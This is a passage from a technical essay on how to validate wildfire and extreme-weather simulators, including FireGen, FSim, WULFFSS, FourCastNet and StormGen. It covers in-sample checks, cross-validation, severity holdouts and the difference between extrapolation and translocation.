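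A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, especially when the validator checks a model against the data used to fit it. Suppose a modeller divides a region's 54 fires by 40 years to get a yearly rate, simulates 40-year Poisson records at that rate, and compares their totals with the real one. The simulated totals centre on 54 and mostly lie between 40 and 68, so the model passes. It would also have passed if the region had had 5 fires or 500, because the fitted rate always centres the simulated totals on the real total. The problem is milder when the fit only partly determines the summary being checked, but p-values still cluster towards 0.5 and the check rejects too rarely. To avoid this, a validator can choose a summary that the fit hardly affects, or keep some data out of the fit.

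### How FireGen generates a fire season

Hineman and colleagues fitted FireGen, the northern California wildfire model mentioned earlier, to 661 fires of at least 1,000 acres from 1984 to 2023. The fires were in ten "pyromes", regions with similar fire histories.

The model first draws where and when fires occur. It treats the centre of each burned area as a random point, with an expected density $\lambda(s,t)$ that depends on location, elevation, the time of year and how dry the air is compared with the average for that month. A Poisson process with this density produced too few very busy months and too few very quiet ones. FireGen therefore multiplies each month's density by a random shock,

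$$U_t=G_t^{\gamma},\qquad G_t\sim\text{Gamma}(\alpha,\alpha).$$

If $\Lambda_t$ is the expected number of fires without the shock, the number $N_t$ with it has variance

$$\text{Var}(N_t)=\mathbb{E}[N_t]+\text{Var}(U_t)\,\Lambda_t^2,$$

whereas a Poisson process has only the first term. The shocks are independent from month to month, so a bad July doesn't make a bad August any more likely, except through dry air.

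Each fire is then given an elliptical shape with random elongation and direction. Its area $A$ follows a shifted lognormal distribution, so $\log(A-c)$ is normal for a fixed shift $c$. The mean of this normal distribution depends on region, season and dryness, while its variance depends only on region. The area is capped so that no fire exceeds its region. Before the cap, the tail has an extreme-value shape parameter of zero, and is much heavier than an exponential tail but lighter than any power law.

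Hineman and colleagues estimated the density by maximum likelihood and the two shock parameters by simulation. For each candidate pair $(\alpha,\gamma)$, they generated 200 histories and scored them on five features of the monthly counts: six quantiles, the total number of fires, the share of months with no fire, the share with exactly one, and the highest count in any month. They had started with the quantiles alone and added the other features one by one until the simulations resembled the record better. They chose the weights of the five features by cross-validation across decades, using the error in the total count as the criterion. FireGen had therefore already been fitted to the total and the highest monthly count when it later reproduced them.

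Such a fit can use very little information. Most of the paper's illustrations use a region in the foothills of the northern Sierra Nevada that had 54 fires in 480 months. Eight of those fires were in one month, so more than 90% of months had none. Four of the six quantiles in the score are therefore zero, and only the 95th and 99th percentiles give any information about busy months.

The improvement in the total count is also puzzling. According to Hineman and colleagues, the Poisson version systematically overestimated the number of fires, and the shock corrected this. But a maximum likelihood fit of this kind of Poisson model should get the total right on average, because the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the intercept is the observed number of fires minus the expected number, and the fit sets it to zero. An overestimate therefore suggests a fault in the numerical approximation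 or the simulation. With the published parameters for the foothills, the shock has a mean of about 0.63, so besides making the months more variable, it cuts the expected number of fires by 37%. The total may match well only because this cut offsets an error elsewhere.

### Checks on 500 simulated histories

FireGen's other checks are more informative because they use summaries that are not in the fitting score. Hineman and colleagues checked the spatial pattern with Ripley's K function. For each distance $r$, it gives the average number of other fires within $r$ of a fire, divided by the overall density of fires. High values mean that fires cluster. In all ten regions, the curve for the real fires lay within the envelope of curves from 500 simulations.

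One region had only ten fires, however, which gives 45 pairs of points, and many different patterns are compatible with 45 distances. The location terms in the density also come from the same fires, so the broad pattern had to match. K does not use dates, so two fires that burned side by side in the same week count the same as two that burned there thirty years apart. The check therefore cannot show whether FireGen produces enough simultaneous fires.

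The paper compares the total area burned in the foothills over 40 years, and the area burned each year, with 500 simulated histories. The real values fell within the simulated range, so Hineman and colleagues conclude that the model captures long-term accumulation, variation between years and extreme fire years. The total is the best of these summaries because a few huge fires can dominate it, whereas the size model was fitted to logarithms, in which a huge fire counts for little more than a large one.

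Falling inside the range of 500 simulations is still an easy test to pass. Suppose the logarithm of the 40-year total is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is plausible for about fifty fires of very unequal size. The most extreme of 500 simulations then lie about three standard deviations from the centre, so the range runs from less than a quarter of the typical total to about 4.5 times it. If the model's typical total were twice the true one, the real total would still fall inside the range about 95% of the time. The check would catch a tenfold error but would usually miss a twofold one, which an insurer would notice.

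The check is even weaker for the tail. In an invented example, two distributions describe the area a fire burns beyond the first 1,000 acres, one lognormal and the other a generalised Pareto with a shape parameter of 0.5. They have the same median and the same level for the largest fire in 54.

| Share of fires above the level | Lognormal (acres) | Generalised Pareto (acres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,100 | 4,100 |
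| 1 in 10 | 22,200 | 21,600 |
| 1 in 54 | 63,500 | 63,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 237,000 | 306,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 539,000 | 990,000 |

The two distributions differ by no more than 3% from the median to the 1-in-54 level, so data from a region with 54 fires are almost no help in choosing between them, and a predictive check on that region would pass both. Yet a fire of more than a million acres is about seven times as likely under the Pareto distribution as under the other.

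Real models differ in the same way. WULFFSS, the simulator for western forests by Williams and colleagues, starts from a generalised Pareto distribution of fire sizes, while FireGen uses a lognormal one. Both papers report good agreement with the record. WULFFSS's agreement on the overall distribution of sizes is largely built in, because Williams and colleagues used the observed fires to correct the simulated sizes. The fitted Pareto made the largest fires too large, so they fitted curves to the discrepancy and subtracted them.

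### The chance of a 685,000-acre year

The most useful estimate in the FireGen paper, and the hardest to check, is the probability that more than 685,000 acres burn across northern California in a given year. Hineman and colleagues simulated each year 10,000 times under its own climate and counted how often the burned area passed that threshold. The probability was between 5% and 10% in most years, 3% to 5% in the quietest years, and over 20% in the year labelled 2023, which had the driest air relative to normal.

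The threshold is roughly the 90th percentile of the historical record, so about four of the forty years must exceed it. If the model's probabilities average 7.5%, the expected number of exceedances is three, and there would be four or more 35% of the time. Four exceedances would therefore be unsurprising, and it is more interesting to check whether the model gave high probabilities to the years that exceeded the threshold.

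The paper lists the exceedances as 2007, 2017, 2019 and 2020 and describes them as in line with the simulations, but official figures contradict the list. CAL FIRE's *2019 Incident Archive* gives 277,285 acres for all of California in 2019, so the northern part cannot have passed 685,000. The list omits 2018, when two northern fires, the Mendocino Complex and the Carr fire, together burned 688,774 acres according to CHDS's *2018 California Wildfires* (2018). *California Wildfires and Acres for all Jurisdictions* (2020) gives a statewide total of 1,975,086 acres for that year. The list also omits 2021, when 2,569,386 acres burned statewide according to CAL FIRE's *2021 Incident Archive*. The Dixie fire alone burned 963,276 of those acres in the northern counties of Butte, Plumas, Lassen and Tehama, according to the CAL FIRE list reproduced by NBC Los Angeles.

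Adding one to each listed year gives 2008, 2018, 2020 and 2021, which fits the official record much better. All four were very large fire years. A CAL FIRE spokesman told NBC Boston (2019) that nearly 1.6 million acres burned statewide in 2008, and CAL FIRE's *2020 Incident Archive* lists 4,304,379 acres for 2020. The most likely explanation is that the years were mislabelled by one, in which case the "2023" attached to the highest probability may also be wrong. If the error also misaligned the fire and climate data, it would have distorted the estimated effect of dry air. That effect is weak anyway. In four of the ten regions, drier air was associated with slightly fewer fires, although the estimates were mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

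The 685,000 acres are a total over all ten regions, but the burned-area checks cover one region at a time. FireGen fits the regions separately and draws each fire's size independently, so only shared seasons and dry air can make several regions burn heavily in the same year. If real regions also share lightning storms, wind and exhausted fire crews, FireGen will produce very large ten-region totals too rarely, even if every region passes its own check.

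The 95% intervals around the published probabilities cover only the noise from using a finite number of simulations, which is about 0.8 percentage points either way for a probability of 20%. They leave out the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients, which is much larger. In the size model, a one-unit increase in the dryness measure multiplies the typical fire size by about 2.3, with a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 4.4. Simulating each year with many plausible sets of coefficients would include this uncertainty and widen the intervals considerably.

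### Testing a burn probability over many fires

Testing a simulator on fires that occurred after it was fitted avoids using the same data for both fitting and testing. The most extensive such test for wildfire was of FSim, the fire-spread simulator that Finney and colleagues described in 2011. The US Forest Service uses FSim to map burn probability, the share of simulated years in which each 270-metre pixel burns.

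One fire cannot refute a burn probability map, because some pixels with a yearly burn probability of, for example, 0.2% should burn every year. The published map gives burnable pixels that burned in no simulated year a nominal probability of 0.00001 rather than zero, so about ten in every million of them should burn each year.

Records from many places together can refute a burn probability map. For example, a map that gives 1,000 separate places a 1% burn probability each per year implies about 70 burns over seven years, with a standard deviation of about 8 if the places burn independently. A count of 140 would then be overwhelming evidence that the probabilities are too low, although it would not identify which of the 1,000 were wrong.

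However, neighbouring pixels often burn in the same fire, just as neighbouring regions share weather. A pixel covers about 18 acres, so the August Complex fire of 2020 burned some 57,000 of them. Researchers in Canada have disagreed about how much a few years of fires can show about a burn-probability map. Beverly and McLoughlin compared such maps with 138 fires in Alberta and found that much of the burned area lay where the maps showed low probabilities. Parisien and colleagues replied that a few years of fires cannot represent the variety of the thousands of simulated years behind such a map. They are right about single pixels and short periods, but a fire agency would have little use for a map that no feasible set of observations could contradict.

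A forecasting contest held for a 2021 conference used a large pooled test. *A marginal modelling approach for predicting wildfire extremes* (D'Arcy, Murphy-Barltrop and colleagues, 2021) describes one entry. The organisers took monthly data for 3,503 grid cells across the United States and withheld 80,000 fire counts and 80,000 burned areas. Entrants had to give the probability that each withheld value fell below each of a list of levels, and the score gave extra weight to the extremes.

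This contest tested filling gaps in a known history, which is easier than predicting new fires. D'Arcy and colleagues estimated each missing value from nearby cells in the same month and year. The organisers also withheld counts and areas in partly different places, so a known area sometimes revealed information about a missing count. For 23% of the withheld counts, the burned area was known to be zero, so the count had to be zero too. For another 15%, the known area showed that there had been at least one fire.

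### The FSim map against the fires of 2016 to 2022

In *Evaluating a simulation-based wildfire burn probability map for the conterminous US*, Carlson tested the FSim map on fires that it could not have used. The map relies on vegetation data from 2014, weather from 1972 to 2012 and fire locations from 1992 to 2015. The test set consisted of 3,112 fires from 2016 to 2022, which burned 163,914 square kilometres. Of the 128 fire regions Carlson analysed, 114 had at least one of these fires.

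Within each region, Carlson sorted the pixels by burn probability and divided them into five classes of equal area. If fires burned at random, each class would contain about 20% of the burned area. The share predicted by the map is the sum of the burn probabilities in a class divided by the sum for the region. On average, the highest class had a predicted share of 53% and an actual share of 40%. The two highest classes together contained 67.8% of the burned area in the detailed results (71% in the abstract), compared with 40% expected by chance and 77% predicted by the map. The map therefore ranks places better than chance but exaggerates the differences between them.

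These shares don't measure the overall amount of fire. If every probability on the map were half the true value, the shares would still be perfect. Carlson therefore compared the average yearly burned area with the map's expectation, region by region. The correlation was moderate, with an R² of 0.30 in the West and 0.23 in the East. In the forested mountains of the Northwest, a zone that also includes much of the Rockies and the Sierra Nevada, 1.2% of the burnable land burned each year, about twice the expected 0.57%. The map also predicted location poorly there, with 28% of the burned area in the highest class instead of the expected 50%. The gap was even wider in the temperate forests of the East, where the share was 32% instead of 61%.

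The largest fires matched the map least. Carlson divided the western fires into three groups by size: 1,723 below the 95th percentile, 109 between the 95th and the 99th, and 26 above the 99th. The top 26 accounted for 27% of the area burned. In the 25 regions that had fires of all three sizes, about three quarters of the area burned by the smallest group lay in the two highest probability classes, compared with less than half for the top 26 fires. Many of the unexpected burns were in high-elevation forest, notably in the Cascades, the northern Sierra Nevada and the southern Rockies. In some regions, including FireGen's foothill region, more than 20% of the burned area fell in the lowest class.

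Carlson's explanation is that the largest fires burn in extreme weather, when forests that are usually too moist can carry fire. That is plausible, but the comparison by size is not entirely fair, because FSim's map combines simulated fires of all sizes. The largest simulated fires probably also spread into low-probability land, since a fire of half a million acres can hardly stay within the most flammable fifth of a region. A fairer test would compare the largest real fires with the largest simulated ones, which requires the individual simulated fires behind the map. Without that comparison, the results by size are suggestive, and the shortfall in the mountain West as a whole is firmer evidence against the map.

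The test period also differed from the calibration period. An average of 23,416 square kilometres burned each year, up from 14,235 in 1992–2015, and 11 of the 26 largest western fires occurred in the summer and autumn of 2020. Carlson argues that such exceptional seasons probably indicate near-future conditions rather than bad luck. If so, a map based on older weather will keep underestimating fire.

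A newer version of the map, which uses vegetation data from 2020 and weather from 2006 to 2020, gives this reading some support. For the western fires of 2021 and 2022, the new map put 47.6% of the burned area in the highest class, compared with 29.1% for the old map, and 1.8% in the lowest class, compared with 7.9%. But two years is a very small test, and because the weather and vegetation data changed together, Carlson could not say which caused the difference.

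### Cross-validation of WULFFSS

Waiting seven years for new fires is rarely practical. Modellers can instead use cross-validation, which means withholding part of the existing record, fitting the model to the rest and predicting the withheld part. Williams and colleagues did this for WULFFSS by refitting it 13 times, each time without a block of three or four consecutive years, so that each year from 1985 to 2024 was left out once. They then refitted it another 13 times, each time without an area of about 500 by 500 kilometres.

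The model lost little accuracy when years or areas were withheld. For the yearly number of western forest fires, the correlation between the record and the average of the simulations was 0.84 with all the data, 0.81 for withheld years and 0.83 for withheld areas. For the logarithm of burned area, the correlation fell from 0.93 to no lower than 0.85. These results make it unlikely that WULFFSS has merely memorised its training data, a possibility that FireGen's checks on simulated histories do not exclude. However, part of the correlation for burned area comes from the strong upward trend that the model and the record share, and a withheld block in the middle of the record has known years on both sides.

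The regional results are less even. In California and Nevada, the model explained only 16% to 21% of the variation in the yearly number of fires. It greatly underestimated the number of fires in 1987 and 2008, when dry thunderstorms ignited many at once, because it has no information about lightning in particular years. In Nevada it overestimated the burned area almost fourfold. Errors of this size can be hidden in an average for the whole West, but they matter to anyone who uses the model for a single state.

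A correlation with the average of many simulations also does not test their spread, which is what matters for rare events. WULFFSS gets much of its spread from its own past errors. It varies the number of fires by multiplying the predicted probabilities by its errors from a randomly drawn year of the training period. It varies their sizes by adding random errors with a standard deviation estimated from the observed fires. Any match between simulated and recorded variability therefore also comes partly from using the same data to build and test the model.

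Even so, the total area burned in 2020 was at the upper edge of the simulated values, although 2020 was in the training data. One such year in forty doesn't show that the model is wrong, since about two years in forty should fall outside a correct 95% range. It is more worrying that WULFFSS simulated the number of fires in 2020 accurately but made them too small in California and the Pacific Northwest. It draws the random part of each fire's size independently, whereas the real fires shared heat waves and, as Williams and colleagues suggest, overstretched fire crews. They acknowledge that errors in fire size are correlated across space and time, but they left this correlation out to avoid overfitting and keep the model interpretable.

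Cross-validation by period could not test this weakness thoroughly, because it withholds years by date, regardless of severity. When the block containing 2020 was left out, the training data still included other severe seasons, from which the model could learn how large a fire can get.

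## Withholding the worst events from training

A severity holdout tests whether a model can produce fires larger than any in its training data. The validator removes the largest fires before training, then checks whether the model still generates fires that large. More common ways of holding out data do not test this.

### Five ways to hold data out

| Holdout | What the validator withholds | What a good score supports |
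|---|---|---|
| Random | Individual records, drawn by lot | The model can fill gaps in the record |
| By period | Whole years or seasons | The model works in other years |
| By region | Whole areas | The model works in other places |
| By event | Every record of one fire or storm | The model works on a new event of familiar size |
| By severity | Every event beyond a fixed level | The model can go beyond the range of its training data |

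A random split is usually the easiest test to pass, because fire and weather records close together in space or time tend to be similar. Two houses on one street face the same flames, and two consecutive days of a heatwave have similar temperatures. If one of the pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a model can score well by largely copying the answer, which is called leakage. *Custom Loss Functions in Fuel Moisture Modeling* (2025) gives the example of fuel moisture readings, where a random sample puts observations from the same location in both sets.

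Which data are withheld can greatly change a model's score. *Explainable GeoAI for urban wildfire structure loss* (2026) tested models that predict which buildings burned in the 2025 Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. Under a random split, a model built from many decision trees had an AUC of 0.921, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen destroyed building above a randomly chosen surviving one 92% of the time. When the test withheld whole one-kilometre blocks, the AUC fell to 0.753, about the same as a simple logistic regression's.

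Withholding spatial blocks reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, because neighbouring blocks touch. *When local gains fail to transfer* (2026), a study of satellite data on wildfires, withheld blocks five kilometres wide and found that a test pixel could still be only 22 to 45 metres from a training pixel. Larger blocks leave fewer test points near an edge. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling* (2025) therefore bases block size on the distance over which observations remain correlated, and tries blocks up to 422 kilometres wide.

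A random split can let a model use later observations to predict earlier ones. *XGBoost meets INLA* (2025), a study of wildfires in Portugal, avoids this by testing the model on each year after fitting it only to earlier years. *A Retrospective Benchmark of Spatiotemporal Covariates for Daily Active-Fire Detection* (2026) also splits its data chronologically, and it withholds two protected areas in the Brazilian savanna, along with their buffer zones.

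Even a chronological split can divide a long fire, putting its early days in the training data and its later days in the test data. *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events* (2026), which concerns wildfire smoke in California, keeps all of a fire's readings at a monitoring site on the same side of the split. It also gives each part of the data a similar mix of light and heavy smoke. This mix makes the scores more stable, but it also means the training data always contain smoke about as heavy as the smoke in the test data.

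None of these splits is designed to test extrapolation, and for the random one it is easy to calculate how little it does. Suppose a random fifth of all fires goes into the test set. The largest fire lands there with probability 0.2, the two largest both do with probability 0.04, and so on. The expected number of test fires larger than every training fire is therefore about

$$0.2+0.2^2+0.2^3+\dots=0.25,$$

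whether the data contain a thousand fires or a million.

Testing on an exceptional year is better but still unreliable. *CanadaFireSat* (2025) used Canada's extreme 2023 fire season as its test year. It warns that the unusual fire patterns may have inflated the scores, and it includes a second, harder test set from the same year. Results sorted by fire size are also hard to interpret. In *Wildfire spread forecasting with Deep Learning* (2025), a network's predicted burn areas overlapped well with the real ones for fires up to 5,000 hectares (about 12,000 acres), but its accuracy declined steadily above 8,500 hectares. The paper attributes the decline to the shortage of large fires in the training data, which is plausible, but large fires may simply be harder to predict. Separating the two explanations would require changing only the training data.

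### An AI weather model trained without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this for storms. They trained FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps, on five versions of the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2015. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms.

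| Training set | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every moment with pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, about a quarter of the data |
| Control | An equal number of other moments, chosen at random |
| No strong western Pacific cyclones | Moments below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific |
| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | Moments below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

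The 988 hPa limit removes roughly the cyclones of Category 3 to 5. Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each training set from different random starting points, then tested all 25 on the 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5. The study defines Category 5 as a pressure below 970 hPa in ERA5 for at least 12 hours.

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the full and control networks showed the storm's pressure falling below 970 hPa, although about a day late. In forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones, the storm first weakened, then strengthened slowly, and stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Forecasts for the other Category 5 storms showed the same pattern. Forecasts that started from a weak storm followed its growth for about a day and then stalled near the 988 hPa limit. Forecasts that started from a storm already beyond the limit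 showed it weakening back towards the range of the training data.

The control networks did about as well as those trained on the full dataset, so a smaller training set cannot explain the failure. Ordinary scores would not have revealed the failure, because the networks trained without strong cyclones were about as good as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of strong cyclones.

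The networks' training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help them predict the withheld tropical cyclones. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a difference in mechanism. Storms outside the tropics grow from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses.

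The test was probably harder than forecasting a real record-breaking storm, because Sun and colleagues also removed, for technical reasons, the two six-hour steps before each moment below 988 hPa. In the remaining data, a tropical cyclone at 992 hPa therefore never deepened past 988 hPa within the next 12 hours, so a network that stopped every storm there had learned its training data correctly. The real record also has a strongest storm, but few others come close to it, whereas the experiment's cutoff interrupted a quarter of all cases. The experiment is strong evidence that FourCastNet cannot get from Category 2 to Category 5 without examples. It is weaker evidence about a storm slightly stronger than any on record, or about other models and hazards.

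### Extrapolation and translocation

The networks trained without strong cyclones from only one ocean did much better in that ocean. They forecast that every tested storm there would intensify, with pressure in many of them falling well below 970 hPa. In the western Pacific, which supplied about half of the removed cyclones, they did about as well as the full networks on 3 of 13 storms.

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability translocation and distinguishes it from extrapolation. A model extrapolates if it forecasts an unprecedented intensity from weaker events in the same place, and translocates if it draws on similar events elsewhere that were at least about as strong.

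The storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 brought an average of 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours to a square of 100 by 100 kilometres around the city. The estimated return period for the day's rainfall was 154 years, with a 90% interval from 38 to 140,000. Five days ahead, the AI weather models GraphCast and AIFS both forecast more than 50 millimetres, although the most in the training data for that area was 33. The training data also contained many storms of the same kind elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more, so the forecasts may not have required extrapolation.

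To test whether GraphCast relied on those storms, the Dubai study trained the model further on ten years of altered data, in which similar storms outside the Dubai area never brought more than 30 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. The rainfall forecast for Dubai dropped to just above 30 millimetres. The forecast of winds and pressure stayed accurate, and GraphCast's global scores hardly changed.

The experiment shows that rainfall elsewhere can change the forecast for Dubai. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate, because it capped the storms' rain rather than removing the storms. The altered data therefore contained many storms of this kind with rainfall falsely cut off at 30 millimetres, which could mislead even a model able to extrapolate. The published comparison also uses the original GraphCast, not a copy given the same extra training on unaltered data. Sun and colleagues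 accept that neither of their two studies rules out some extrapolation.

Which events a validator should withhold depends on whether the test is of translocation or extrapolation. Removing the largest fires from California while keeping those in other regions tests translocation, but testing extrapolation requires removing them from every region. A fire agency may need only translocation if the kind of fire it fears has already happened in a similar forest elsewhere.

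Translocation may also explain two results about river flow that seem to conflict. Both concern LSTMs, neural networks that process sequences such as daily rainfall. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, found that an LSTM stayed relatively accurate on extreme flows, compared with two conventional models, even when the training period contained no extreme events. But they defined extremes by return period, which is relative to each river. A flow that is extreme for a small river can be ordinary for a large one, so a network trained on many rivers may still have been trained on flows of similar size.

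Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained an LSTM on 196 Swiss river basins and found that it could not predict flows above a theoretical limit, which was well below the most extreme flows in the training data. Networks of the usual design have such a limit because their last layer computes $b+\sum_i w_i h_i$, where every $h_i$ lies between −1 and 1, so the output cannot exceed $b+\sum_i |w_i|$ however heavy the rainfall. A validator can calculate this bound from the weights without withholding any events from training.

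### Records broken after training

Records set after a model's training period can test it on more severe events than it was trained on, without anyone removing data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected the cases in 2018 and 2020 in which the weather at a place on land broke its 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. For 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. HRES, the European Centre's physics-based forecast, beat the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on these cases at almost all lead times, although the AI models were mostly better over all days.

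Van Velthoven and colleagues criticised this comparison because of the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the dilemma by also comparing HRES with one version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record. HRES was again better, though on far fewer cases. The large counts are also weaker evidence than they appear, because one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring grid cells.

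The records were also local, so many of these events probably had stronger counterparts elsewhere in the training data. A temperature that breaks the January record in Siberia, for example, is ordinary further south. Smoothing may therefore explain the results as well as failure to extrapolate. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) compared six AI models with physics-based systems at lead times of 10 to 15 days. The AI models generally predicted fewer heat extremes correctly than the European Centre's physics-based system, largely because their maps were too smooth, though better training methods reduced the problem.

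More recent results are less discouraging. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that, for 178 storms, newer AI ensembles tracked tropical cyclones better than the leading physics-based ensemble but still underestimated peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model whose forecasts of cyclone track, intensity and size are as accurate as those leading operational models make a day or more later. Its training data include a global database of past cyclones, so its success suggests that AI models can forecast strong storms well when they have examples to learn from, but does not show that it can extrapolate.

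### StormGen and Hurricane Harvey

These tests all concern forecasts. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) applied a severity holdout to a generative model called StormGen, which produces hourly rainfall maps for a whole storm over southeast Texas. StormGen starts from the storm's first hours, normally six, and a short description of the storm to generate, such as its duration and highest rainfall rate. A neural network estimates the rest of the storm, and a diffusion model adds random variation, so the same opening hours can lead to many different storms.

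The data contain 389 storms from 2015 to 2024, 268 of them for training. They come from the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), a US weather model that takes in radar and other observations, so the reference is partly model output.

Tsao and colleagues withheld from training all 96 storm windows whose combination of duration and peak rainfall fell beyond a chosen extreme boundary, including Hurricane Harvey of 2017. StormGen then generated 32 versions of each withheld storm. It received the storm's opening rainfall and a general request for an extreme storm, based on the training data, but not the storm's own duration or peak. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the versions (about 11) came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak (for a 40-hour storm, a duration between 32 and 50 hours). This share did not decline systematically for the more severe storms.

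StormGen can therefore produce storms beyond the boundary. The 34.4% is harder to interpret without a baseline. Suppose the withheld storms spanned a factor of three in duration and a factor of two in peak rainfall, and the members were scattered evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, regardless of how each storm began. About 26% of them would still match a storm in the middle of the range by chance. Comparing each storm with members generated from another storm's opening hours would provide a baseline.

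It is also unclear how extreme the withheld events were. If the 96 windows were separate storms, they would be a quarter of the archive, which is too large a share to be the far tail. If several windows came from the same storm, there were fewer than 96 independent tests, and milder windows from some of those storms may have remained in training. Tsao and colleagues do not give the rule that separated withheld windows from training windows, though they state that Harvey was entirely absent from training.

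For Harvey, StormGen received one hour of rainfall from around landfall and generated 64 continuations. Over the next 24 hours, their median rainfall in two adjoining catchments north of downtown Houston was 268 millimetres, and one in ten exceeded about 460. The reference was 168 millimetres, so the median was 60% too high. Tsao and colleagues describe this as a successful reconstruction of the storm's extreme catchment totals, which seems generous. The reference lies within the generated range, but that range is wide, and the overestimate is consistent with StormGen's general tendency to generate longer and wetter storms.

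In a separate comparison without the severity holdout, Tsao and colleagues measured how many severe storms have a close counterpart in a catalogue of synthetic ones. They used the most severe 2% of reference storms, ranked by duration and peak rainfall together. StormGen's catalogue covered about 45% of these storms, and an equally large catalogue of observed storms covered 33%. Stochastic storm transposition, a standard method that moves observed storms to new places within a region, covered 3%. The confidence intervals for StormGen and the observed catalogue overlap at every level of severity, so Tsao and colleagues conclude only that StormGen matches a real catalogue of the same size.

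Coverage also rises when a model produces too many severe storms. If each of $n$ independent synthetic storms has a probability $q$ of matching a given reference storm, the chance of at least one match is $1-(1-q)^n$. With 6,000 storms and $q=1/10{,}000$, this is 45%. A model that produced such storms twice as often would reach 70%, even if the lower rate were correct. StormGen's tendency towards long, wet storms may therefore have raised its coverage.

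### From withheld events to unseen ones

A severity holdout is meant to show something about events that nobody has recorded. The argument from the withheld events to the unseen ones depends on four premises:

1. The training data contained neither the withheld events nor anything that would give them away.
2. The model produced them without information that would be unavailable for an unseen event.
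3. The developers did not choose or adjust the model after seeing its results on them.
4. Unseen events go beyond the full record in much the same way as the withheld events go beyond the rest of it.

If all four hold, the same method, trained on the full record, can probably produce events somewhat beyond it. Estimating risk requires one more:

5. The model produces such events as often as they really occur.

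Leakage, as with the StormGen windows, casts doubt on the claim that the withheld events were absent from training. Conditioning is a separate problem. StormGen received the first hours of each withheld storm, along with a request for something extreme. Those hours may already show that the storm is unusual, and the request supplies part of the answer. A planner who wants a thousand synthetic years doesn't have the first hours of the worst storm in them. A stricter test would have the model generate whole seasons without any hint that a storm should be extreme. Because conditioning makes the test easier, a pass is weaker evidence for the model, but a failure is stronger evidence against it. For example, some of FourCastNet's forecasts started from cyclones that were already stronger than any in its training data, and the model still weakened them.

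Tsao and colleagues argue that they cannot have tuned StormGen to the withheld storms, because they fixed the severity ranking and the exclusion rule before generating anything. Fixing these in advance prevents developers from moving the boundary afterwards, but they could still try several versions of a model and report the one that did best. If luck alone makes the match rate vary between versions with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the best of ten versions will have a match rate that is, on average, almost eight points too high. Anyone who builds a storm generator for Houston has also heard of Harvey and is likely to favour designs that allow for such a storm. A second set of severe events, withheld until the end, would help, but a short record rarely has enough of them for two sets.

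Whether unseen events resemble the withheld ones depends mostly on whether the same mechanism produces them. The withheld Texas storms may have been longer and heavier versions of the storms that remained in training. If so, the test shows that StormGen can scale up a familiar kind of storm, but not that it can produce one that develops differently. A change of mechanism was decisive for FourCastNet, since training on even very deep storms outside the tropics did not help it with tropical ones. Wildfire may be more like the FourCastNet case, since Carlson found that the largest western fires burned much more high-elevation forest than smaller fires did. If the next record fire involves a combination of wind, drought and fuel that no recorded fire had, a holdout drawn from recorded fires cannot test whether a model can generate it.

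The choice of severity measure matters for the same reason. A holdout of all fires above 100,000 acres would leave the Eaton fire in training, although it destroyed ten times as many structures as the much larger August Complex. To test whether a model can generate several huge fires at once, the validator has to withhold whole months, such as August 2020, rather than single fires.

The premise about frequency is the hardest to support, partly because a severity holdout distorts the frequencies in the training data. Suppose 5% of fires exceed a level $u$ and the validator removes them. A model that perfectly reproduced the remaining data would never produce a fire above $u$. To pass, a model must produce fires more severe than any in its training data, and those data do not directly show how often such fires should occur.

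A validator can still test the frequency just beyond the boundary by telling the fitting procedure where the cut was made. If $n$ fires remain and the fitted distribution is $F$, the expected number of removed fires is

$$n\,\frac{1-F(u)}{F(u)},$$

which the validator can compare with the number actually removed. With 30 removed fires, the counting error is about 5.5, so a model that expects 15 or 60 is clearly wrong if the fires are independent. StormGen's holdout cannot provide this check, because every member answered a request for an extreme storm. Tsao and colleagues write that the frequency and size of its storms need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate return levels.

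Withheld data cannot test a model's estimates for events larger than any in the withheld set, and agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at the next. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained an emulator on 100 years of output from the climate model PlaSim and used it to generate 50,000 summers. The emulator's return periods for week-long heatwaves were wrong even on a scale of decades. For France, its estimate was right at a return period of about 2,000 years, but only because its curve happened to cross the correct one there. They could recognise the coincidence because they had also run PlaSim itself for 50,000 summers, far more than any observed record contains.

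## Tests in simulated worlds where the answer is known

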